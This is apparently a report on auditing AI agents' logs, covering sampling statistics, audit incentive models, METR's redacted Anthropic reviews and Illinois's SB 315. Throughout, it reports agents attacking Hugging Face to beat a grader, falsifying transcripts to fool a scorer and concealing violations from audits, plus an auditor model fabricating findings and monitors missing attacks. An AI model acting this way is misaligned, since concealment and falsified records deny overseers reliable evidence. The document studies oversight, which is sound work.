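Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every violation. An auditor can correct the estimate for the model's known error rates. In the example, the model flags 3.095% of all transcripts. Subtracting the 3% false-positive rate and dividing by 0.95 (the 98% detection rate minus the 3% false-positive rate) gives the true rate of 0.1%.

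This only works if the auditor knows the error rates very precisely. If the reader actually flagged 2.9% of the harmless transcripts and the auditor assumed 3%, the same calculation would give a violation rate slightly below zero. With violations in 10% of transcripts, the same mistake would only change the estimate from 10% to 9.9%. Hall and Thompson's conclusion is therefore sound for common violations, but the auditor needs another method for rare ones.

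### Reading a random sample

People can read a small random sample instead. If a share *p* of transcripts contains a violation, the chance that one randomly chosen transcript is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If 1% of transcripts contain violations, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The size of the full collection hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

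| Share of transcripts with a violation | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

An auditor who reads a random sample of 299 transcripts and finds no violations can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all transcripts contain one. In a collection of a million, almost 10,000 transcripts could still contain violations. Sampling can therefore show that misbehaviour is uncommon, but it is likely to miss a single serious incident. If a client asks about a specific event, such as an email sent on 4 March, the auditor should read the log of that run.

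The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every violation in the sample. A reader who notices only 80% of them needs to read 373 transcripts instead of 299. The auditor must also draw the sample from a complete list of transcripts, because a random sample of those the operator chooses to hand over gives no information about the rest.

Auditors can also sample unflagged transcripts for violations the AI reader missed, but this is a weak check on a good reader. Of the million transcripts above, 969,050 were unflagged, and 20 of those contain violations. A person would have to read about 135,000 unflagged transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. A smaller sample would still show whether the reader had completely missed a common type of violation.

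### How agents might respond to audits

So far, the auditor's methods have had no effect on the agents. But many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to defeat a check they expected. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses economic theory to work out when random audits would deter such an agent and when they would only teach it to hide.

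In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much to conceal, which may take effort. The provider that trains the agent sets the probability of an audit and the size of the penalty, which is a loss of score in the objective the agent is trained to pursue. The agent knows these rules and chooses whatever gives it the highest expected score.

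An invented example shows why more audits can have a mixed effect. Suppose the penalty is 20 points and an audit always finds an unconcealed violation. An agent that conceals a violation loses 4 points but reduces the chance that an audit finds it to one in ten. Some agents would gain 4 points from a violation and others would gain 10.

| Agent's gain | Provider audits 10% of actions | Provider audits 30% of actions |
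|---|---|---|
| 4 points | Violates openly; 10% chance of being caught | Follows the rules |
| 10 points | Violates openly; 10% chance of being caught | Violates and conceals; 3% chance of being caught |

With 100 agents of each type, the extra audits halve the number of violations, from 200 to 100, but the number the provider catches falls from about 20 to 3. A provider that judged its progress by the number of cases it found would think it had nearly eliminated the problem. Gans and Holden prove that more auditing leads the agents that still commit violations to conceal more, and that the share of these agents the provider catches can fall. The harm each of these agents does to others can also rise.

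A larger penalty can fix this. For each way of violating the rules, the audit rate needed for deterrence is:

`(gain − cost of concealment) / (chance that an audit finds it × penalty)`

The provider has to use the highest value across all the ways available to the agent. If the penalty in the example rises from 20 points to 1,000, an open violation worth 10 points requires audits of only 1% of actions, and a concealed one requires 6%. Because the provider writes the agent's objective, it can in principle raise the penalty as far as it likes, which an employer cannot do to an employee. Rare audits can then deter every type of agent, under three conditions:

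- some evidence of the violation survives concealment
- the agent cannot find out before acting whether an audit will take place
- the penalty can exceed the reward for the task

The first condition is the most important for log designers. If concealment destroyed all the evidence in the example, the chance of detection would be zero, and an agent with 10 points to gain would net 6 points regardless of the penalty or the number of audits. The provider would have to make the evidence harder to destroy, increase what the agent loses by concealing its actions, or reduce what it gains by breaking the rules.

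Gans and Holden argue that the evidence held up fairly well in the Hugging Face attack but that the other two conditions failed. The worst the agents expected was disqualification, which meant losing at most the credit for the task. Many had tasks they could not solve legitimately, so they would have earned no credit by stopping either. Agents that believed they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. Because the grader was fixed in advance, the agents had reason to find out how it worked. Giving them some credit for stopping and reporting that a task was impossible would have changed these incentives.

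The argument fits the attack well, but the attack is one case, and the researchers knew its outcome. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, points out that the result is a theoretical prediction and that Gans and Holden did not test their proposed controls in a company's working systems. The assumption about penalties is the most doubtful. A real model may not pursue the objective its developer wrote, and Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not change which action an agent prefers.

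The invoice firm could not use penalties anyway, because it did not train its agent. It could still store its logs where the agent could not reach them. Its auditor could also choose which runs to check after they had finished, so the agent could not find out in advance.

### Reducing the readers' errors

Auditors can make AI readers more reliable in several ways, though the evidence for most of them is thin or comes from related work.

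The agent that left out much of the data for METR's chart would have been easy to catch if it had been required to report how many records it used. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing agents, treats a partly observed record as evidence only about the part observed. If an AI reader stops halfway through a transcript, the auditor should report the second half as unread. A program can count what the reader has covered and confirm that every passage it quotes appears in the transcript. Neither check would show whether the transcript is true, and AI readers did poorly at spotting altered logs in the Hearsay experiments.

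**Adjusting the instructions.** Wijk and colleagues changed their prompts during the investigation and got somewhat better results, though they did not measure the improvement. Their experience suggests, for example, telling the model reading the logs to state plainly when an agent deceived someone and not to treat approval from other agents as permission.

**Using a second reader from another developer.** If a second reader with the same error rates checked the 30,950 flags in the example, and its errors were independent of the first reader's, it would keep 960 real violations and about 900 false alarms. It would wrongly dismiss 20 real violations, but more than half of the remaining flags would be real. If it instead repeated half of the first reader's false alarms, about 15,000 false alarms would remain, and only 6% of the remaining flags would be real.

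The benefit therefore depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom* raises the same concern about an agent and the AI that audits it. Suppose each misses a certain kind of fault 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time. Models from one company may share training data and methods, so a reader from another company seems safer.

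There is some evidence that an auditor who relies on one AI model may get a result that another model would contradict. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), AI auditors based on GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 disagreed widely about how often a DeepSeek model complied with harmful requests. Those auditors were questioning a model, not reading stored logs, and their disagreement does not show which of them was right.

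Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they rewarded it for each investigation separately, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They got better results by rewarding the better of two investigations, but they also had to include models without hidden behaviours to keep false positives low. In their best version, half of the training used such models, and the small model matched a much larger one on their overall measure. This is good evidence about training, and auditors who buy a finished model can apply the same lesson by testing it on many ordinary transcripts from the operator they are auditing, since its false-positive rate may be different on that operator's data.

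An auditor can also add transcripts with known violations to the logs and count how many the AI model finds. The result can depend heavily on which examples the auditor chooses. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same AI monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. An auditor who reports a detection rate should therefore say where the test cases came from.

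## METR's reports on Anthropic and what was redacted

An auditor can explain its findings to the public only as far as its agreement with the company allows. METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk several times since 2025, and Anthropic's control over what METR publishes has ranged from a full veto to a right to remove non-public facts. Most of these reviews concern models and research, not the logs of particular agents, but a company could impose the same terms on an auditor who reads logs.

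### The 2025 pilot

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic had given a small METR team both the full text and the version it planned to publish, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out.

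Anthropic also asked METR to comment on the redactions. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts fairly balanced secrecy against the public interest, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had cut technical details of how it filters data and trains models, how its models differ from one another, and how its internal research was going. It had marked each cut in the text. METR found the redactions reasonable. It said the ones that mattered to its own assessment were an estimate of how much more computing went into Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that this information existed and that METR had received it. METR could not verify the estimate directly.

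METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that the company had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers, though it could describe how one of them changed. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. After METR asked for details, the company found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR also used employee interviews to check the answers, but this check was weak because it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published.

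A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. The two sides had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for confidential information and would not judge the conclusions. Anthropic made no changes to the text. The understanding worked here, but it would have given METR little protection if its conclusions had been damaging to Anthropic.

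### Later reviews under the older terms

METR (2026) published two versions of its next sabotage review, on Claude Opus 4.6, and explained how they differed. METR had again read Anthropic's unredacted report.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May, notes that Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had summarised without publishing, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research, and a survey of how staff used the models. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. A company can therefore withhold a great deal without redacting anything, so the number of redactions does not show how much was withheld.

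In their review of 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues examined the part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) that covers the risk of models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. This part is more than 60 pages long and also describes how Anthropic monitors the agents its staff use. The reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report, so they could judge Anthropic's argument but not the records behind it.

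Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes, mostly to the wording, after hearing the company's comments, and kept all their conclusions. Disclosing this is reassuring about this review, but it does not remove the main problem with a veto, which is that the public might never learn that a blocked review existed. Readers who see several favourable reviews done under such terms cannot be sure that no unfavourable ones were blocked.

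### The terms of October 2026

METR published a new policy on risk assessments on 14 October. According to its later reports, the policy allows METR to say whether a company used its right to redact and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on what the company removed. Readers can then tell whether the company removed a few trade secrets or the report's main evidence.

The next day, Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the private information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

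Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions under the new arrangement. The company kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), so it could still remove evidence for those conclusions from a report.

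On 5 November, METR applied its new policy in two reports. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the speedup is due to AI. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines what Anthropic told the public about the same subject in August.

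| Publication | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic withheld | What METR could say about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Full and redacted risk report, internal documents, written answers, some staff | Review before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Technical details in its own report; its checklist answers | Whether the cuts were justified, and which ones mattered |
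| Review of 20 October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Veto and redaction | Nothing from METR's review | That Anthropic had removed nothing |
| Review of 5 November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | Some non-public information | A description of every redaction important to the conclusions |
| Assessment of 5 November 2026 | Internal measurements, forecasts, scores of unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | A table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss |

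### The assessment of AI-accelerated research

METR staff worked on the November assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. METR received measurements from several stages of training, the amount of computing used at each stage, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

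Most of the team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the pace seen from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..." METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but it had difficulty even describing some of the redactions without revealing what they covered.

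METR's solution was a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the evidence METR saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much Anthropic's methods have improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can learn from the table which parts of the argument are hidden, but not how strongly each hidden item supports the conclusion or whether some of the evidence contradicts it.

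#### What a reader can still check

The public part of the case rests mainly on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, and its main estimate is that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward. In invented figures, that could be a rise of 10 points a year before and 19 points a year after. If the earlier period was unusually slow, and 12 points a year would have been more typical, the later rate would be only about 1.6 times the typical one.

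METR published enough detail to show how fragile this calculation is. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4.

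A reader can therefore examine the method but not rerun the whole calculation. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is much clearer in the scores of unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

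| Finding | What readers can examine | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | METR's method, its alternative estimates, and scores of released models | Scores of unreleased models, and the dates when staff began using them |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast overall | The public benchmark analysis | METR's reading of the redacted measurements |
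| AI probably accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | METR's account of its interviews and staff polls | How METR weighed these against evidence it could not publish |
| No clear bottleneck will stop further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis of bottlenecks |

The last finding, as Mowshowitz summarises it, may matter most to anyone forecasting the next year, and it is the one readers are least able to check. METR also called the 80% figure a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

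Readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. Two competent teams could have read the same files and reached different figures. By contrast, if an auditor reports that a mail server recorded two emails when the agent's log recorded one, readers mainly have to trust that the auditor copied the records correctly.

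Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. It did not mention that the result applied only to well-specified tasks or that the range of plausible figures was wide.

#### Matters a redaction statement does not cover

Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact, and a list of redactions would not have revealed the change. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed it. Auditors of agents would need the same freedom, because an operator can affect the result more by withdrawing access to one set of logs halfway through an audit than by deleting a few names from the report.

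METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, which is a sensible safeguard, especially when the public cannot repeat the analysis.

### A difference between the public and private reports

The companion review shows what an outsider with private access can add. In the public version of its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered the true figure more likely to be lower than higher. But Anthropic also wrote there that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible.

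METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". That wording was consistent with the estimate, but most readers would not have guessed that the figure was so close to two or so uncertain. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by then.

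An agent's operator could mislead readers in a similar way. If a firm reported that "fewer than 2%" of its agent's emails lacked approval, and the logs showed 1.97%, an auditor could correct the impression by publishing the exact figure, without publishing any of the emails. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish a comparison that reflected badly on Anthropic's wording.

### The dispute over the redactions

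Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Any company would want to keep such information from competitors, but there is also a safety argument for withholding it here, because a report warning that AI development is accelerating could speed it up further by explaining how to do so.

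Redactions also make companies more willing to show outsiders their internal records. A company is especially unlikely to share training measurements with someone who can publish them freely. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report would not have existed without them. Without the assessment, the public would have had only Anthropic's statement that the factor was below two.

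Anthropic wanted the evidence kept secret and also decided whether secrecy was justified. In 2025, METR weighed Anthropic's redactions against the public interest and said it agreed with them. In November, it reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so readers cannot assume it agrees with redactions it does not criticise.

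Before the assessment appeared, Cotra gave three reasons for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety practices from public documents, so vague reports slow the spread of good practices. Outside scientists cannot contribute to safety standards without the facts. And nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one without seeing its evidence and methods. She accepted that some redactions are necessary to protect intellectual property.

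Her first reason is weaker for the November assessment, because some of what rivals would have learned was how to speed up their research. The other two apply in full. Cotra wrote of METR's earlier report on OpenAI's agents that a careful reader's interpretation was about as good as her own. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR could say that of the November assessment, even though METR had eleven weeks at Anthropic and the investigators had only six days at OpenAI.

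Others could read the full report without Anthropic's competitors seeing it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see it, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company. Lawmakers would need technical advisers to interpret the data. An independent body could also appoint a second evaluator to examine the same files, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits in general. In the meantime, METR could publish a hash of the unredacted report, so anyone who later received the full text could check that it had not been altered.

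### What the terms would mean for agent logs

The assessment of research speed relied on scores, training measurements and interviews, and did not involve reconstructing what any agent had done. Such evidence reveals a lot about how a company builds its models, often more than the record of a disputed action would. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how the model was trained from the recipient and time of the invoice agent's email, so the main argument for Anthropic's redactions would rarely justify redacting such details.

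The argument is stronger for a model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI let the Hugging Face investigators quote only sparingly. Logs also contain customers' data and details of security weaknesses, which an auditor may have good reason to withhold. An operator with an unrestricted right to redact non-public information could remove much more, because almost everything in a log is non-public. It could let an auditor say that an agent broke a rule but remove the rule, the action and the date. An auditor with the right to say that important evidence is missing could at least warn readers, but they still could not check the finding.

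### The investigation of Claude's break-ins

METR has a separate project that does concern agent logs. In September, it agreed with Anthropic to investigate incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that all four known cases occurred in tests built by the same partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

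Anthropic found the first three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. An incident can therefore go undetected because its transcript was never selected for review, even if the reviewers, human or AI, make no mistakes.

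Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from agents that other agents had started. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The wider search is much better evidence than the first, and it found all four known cases again, which is a useful test of the process. But four cases are too few to estimate how many others it might miss. The first scan could also miss a transcript with no recognisable sign of internet access, and the second relied on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models.

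On 5 December, METR's front page featured the investigation of OpenAI's agents and a test of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring, but no report on the Claude incidents. The page lists only selected work.

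## The Illinois law requiring annual audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such audits of frontier developers. The audits will be mandatory, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could have refused to let METR's staff in.

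### Which developers and risks it covers

The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later modifications, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. The invoice firm would not be covered, however large it grew, because it did not train the model behind its agent.

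The act deals only with catastrophic risk, so it does not cover mistakes such as an email sent to the wrong client. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

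From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages these risks. The audits begin on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

### What the auditor must judge

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act. This section requires the developer to follow its framework and sets rules for updating it, publishing reports about new models and making truthful statements about risk. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority.

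The act's wording gives the audit a narrower scope than Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, which presents the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the act in general. The duties to report serious incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections of the act, so the auditor does not have to check them directly.

The auditor also does not have to judge whether the framework is any good. The framework must address ten topics, such as securing unreleased models against theft, but the developer decides what to promise on each, so a company could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

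### Rules for the auditor

| Subject | Rule | What the act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety | Who decides whether an auditor qualifies; there is no licence or register |
| Financial interest | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other | Whether free use of the developer's models counts |
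| Payment | The developer may pay, but not on terms that depend on the result | How much of an auditor's income may come from one client |
| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of documents published under the act | Who decides what is necessary; whether the auditor may interview staff |

An accounting firm could probably meet the competence rule by contracting with a few specialists. METR already has the specialists, but a strict reading of "financial interest" might rule it out because it gets free access to models. The act also does not expressly stop an auditor from selling consulting services to the developer it audits, as Enron's auditor did. The developer chooses its own auditor, and nobody inspects the auditor's work.

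To protect their secrets, developers may require auditors to work on company premises and forbid them to take notes, copy documents or remove anything. Some restrictions are reasonable, given METR's own security incidents. But without notes, an auditor will struggle to show later what a finding was based on, and a ban on removing anything would prevent the auditor from keeping even a hash of the logs.

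### Publication and redaction

The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any "material deviations" and recommendations for improvement
- the assessment of internal controls
- the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed
- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
- the lead auditor's signature

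Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the act. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report, so the first public reports might appear long after January 2028.

The developer makes the redactions and may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

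These grounds are narrower than the terms METR accepted at Anthropic in November, which let the company remove any non-public information. A developer in Illinois could not cut a finding just because it was embarrassing. The act gives "confidential business information" as a reason to restrict the auditor's note-taking, but not as a reason to redact the report. "Trade secrets" could still cover a great deal, including most of what Anthropic withheld in November. The act gives the auditor no right to comment on the redactions, and the developer may bind the auditor to confidentiality, so readers may hear only the developer's side.

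#### Whether the state can see the full report

No state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out. The attorney general and the agency may ask for the report, but the developer can make the same redactions for them as for the public.

The bill originally gave them much more access. The first *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), filed on 11 May, would have let both offices see the report with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". Eight days later, a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) replaced this with the current rule. It also moved the audits from 2027 to 2028 and added the rules on competence, financial interest and payment. The 11 May text would have required the auditor to list every instance of noncompliance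 found, while the final act requires only material deviations. According to Capitol Wolf, that week's amendments drew on requests from the emergency agency, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, so the reduction in access was not necessarily a developer's request.

The act's most serious weakness is that if a developer redacts too much, the officials who could sue it have no easy way to find out. The act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one. The attorney general might be able to get one in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

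### Internal agents and their logs

The act covers models that a developer uses internally. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the developer must also send the agency a summary of any assessment of this risk. The public cannot obtain these summaries through freedom of information requests.

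The Illinois act does not require developers to keep any particular log of what their agents do. It has no rules on hashing logs, keeping copies outside the company or testing whether logs are complete. Its retention rules cover the audit report and redacted information, not agents' transcripts, so a developer could delete a transcript months before an audit. By contrast, the EU's rules for high-risk systems will include a minimum period for keeping logs.

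The incident rules don't fill this gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, but it is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would have qualified, since nobody was hurt. The only category that might fit requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts to fool a scorer they imagined, but it is debatable whether that meets the definition.

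### Auditing a promise to monitor agents

Much therefore depends on what a developer writes in its framework. Suppose it promises to monitor every agent that staff run on company systems and to have an engineer review each serious alert within 24 hours. The auditor and the developer would first need to agree on what makes an alert serious and what counts as an agent, such as whether to include agents started by other agents. The auditor could then make three checks, shown here with invented results.

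| Check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did monitoring cover every run? | Compare the monitoring system's list of runs with the records of the servers that host the model | Servers recorded 2,000,000 runs; the monitor has 1,940,000 |
| Did engineers review alerts in time? | Times of a random sample of 59 serious alerts | All reviewed within 24 hours |
| Does the monitor notice misconduct? | Harmless test runs that break a rule | 18 of 20 raised an alert |

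The first check matters most because it is the only one that reveals the 60,000 missing runs, although the company controls both sets of records. The second result gives 95% confidence that engineers reviewed fewer than 5% of serious alerts late. The third result belongs in the assessment of internal controls, but it does not show a broken promise, because the company promised to monitor its agents, not to catch every violation.

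Under Zhao's strict rule, a single unmonitored run would contradict a promise to monitor "every" agent. The Illinois auditor has to decide whether failing to monitor 3% of runs is a "material deviation", a term the act does not define. The auditor might reasonably find substantial compliance if the missing runs came from one team testing a customer service chatbot, but 3% would be alarming if the unmonitored agents could change the company's training code. Two competent auditors could disagree, so a useful report would include the figure and a description of what the unmonitored agents could do.

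If the framework promised only to monitor internal agents "where appropriate", the same evidence would hardly show a breach. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which supports the law, warns that several developers' existing frameworks contain commitments too vague to audit. The penalties may make this worse. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so it can reduce its legal risk by making vague commitments. The law also lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

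### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
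| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says it was removed during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The Illinois audits could still benefit people in both states, because anyone can read the published reports and a developer will probably write one framework to satisfy all three laws.

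All three states let developers comply by following an equivalent federal standard. Only Illinois requires that standard to include independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Those federal audits would have to cover incident reporting, even though the state's own audits largely leave it out.

### The dispute over auditing standards

The act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Writing for the trade association NetChoice, Bos (2026) argued in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* that no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models and that nobody certifies the auditors. She asked Pritzker to veto the bill or strike the audit clause. CCIA, another technology trade association, wanted Illinois to first study whether credible auditors and standards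 exist, as it said Virginia and Connecticut were doing (*SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)*, 2026).

Senator John Curran, a Republican, had raised a version of this objection in committee, saying he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. The 19 May amendment added the competence rule, and Curran later became a co-sponsor. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it.

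Supporters reply that the audit is modest because it checks whether a developer kept its own promises, not how dangerous a model is. The NYU centre also expects the 2028 deadline to encourage people to develop the missing methods and expertise, and suggests that the state publish guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

Standards for this work are unsettled, as critics say, but that is a better reason to issue guidance than to veto the act. Accountants already check whether organisations follow their written procedures, and an auditor could check in the same way whether a company reviewed its alerts on time. It is harder to say how much evidence the auditor needs before concluding that the monitoring works, and the act doesn't specify an assurance level. The state could help by advising auditors to compare a monitoring system's records with a second source.

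Bos's warning about the burden on startups is weaker because the audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million, which would be about 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

### Federal pre-emption

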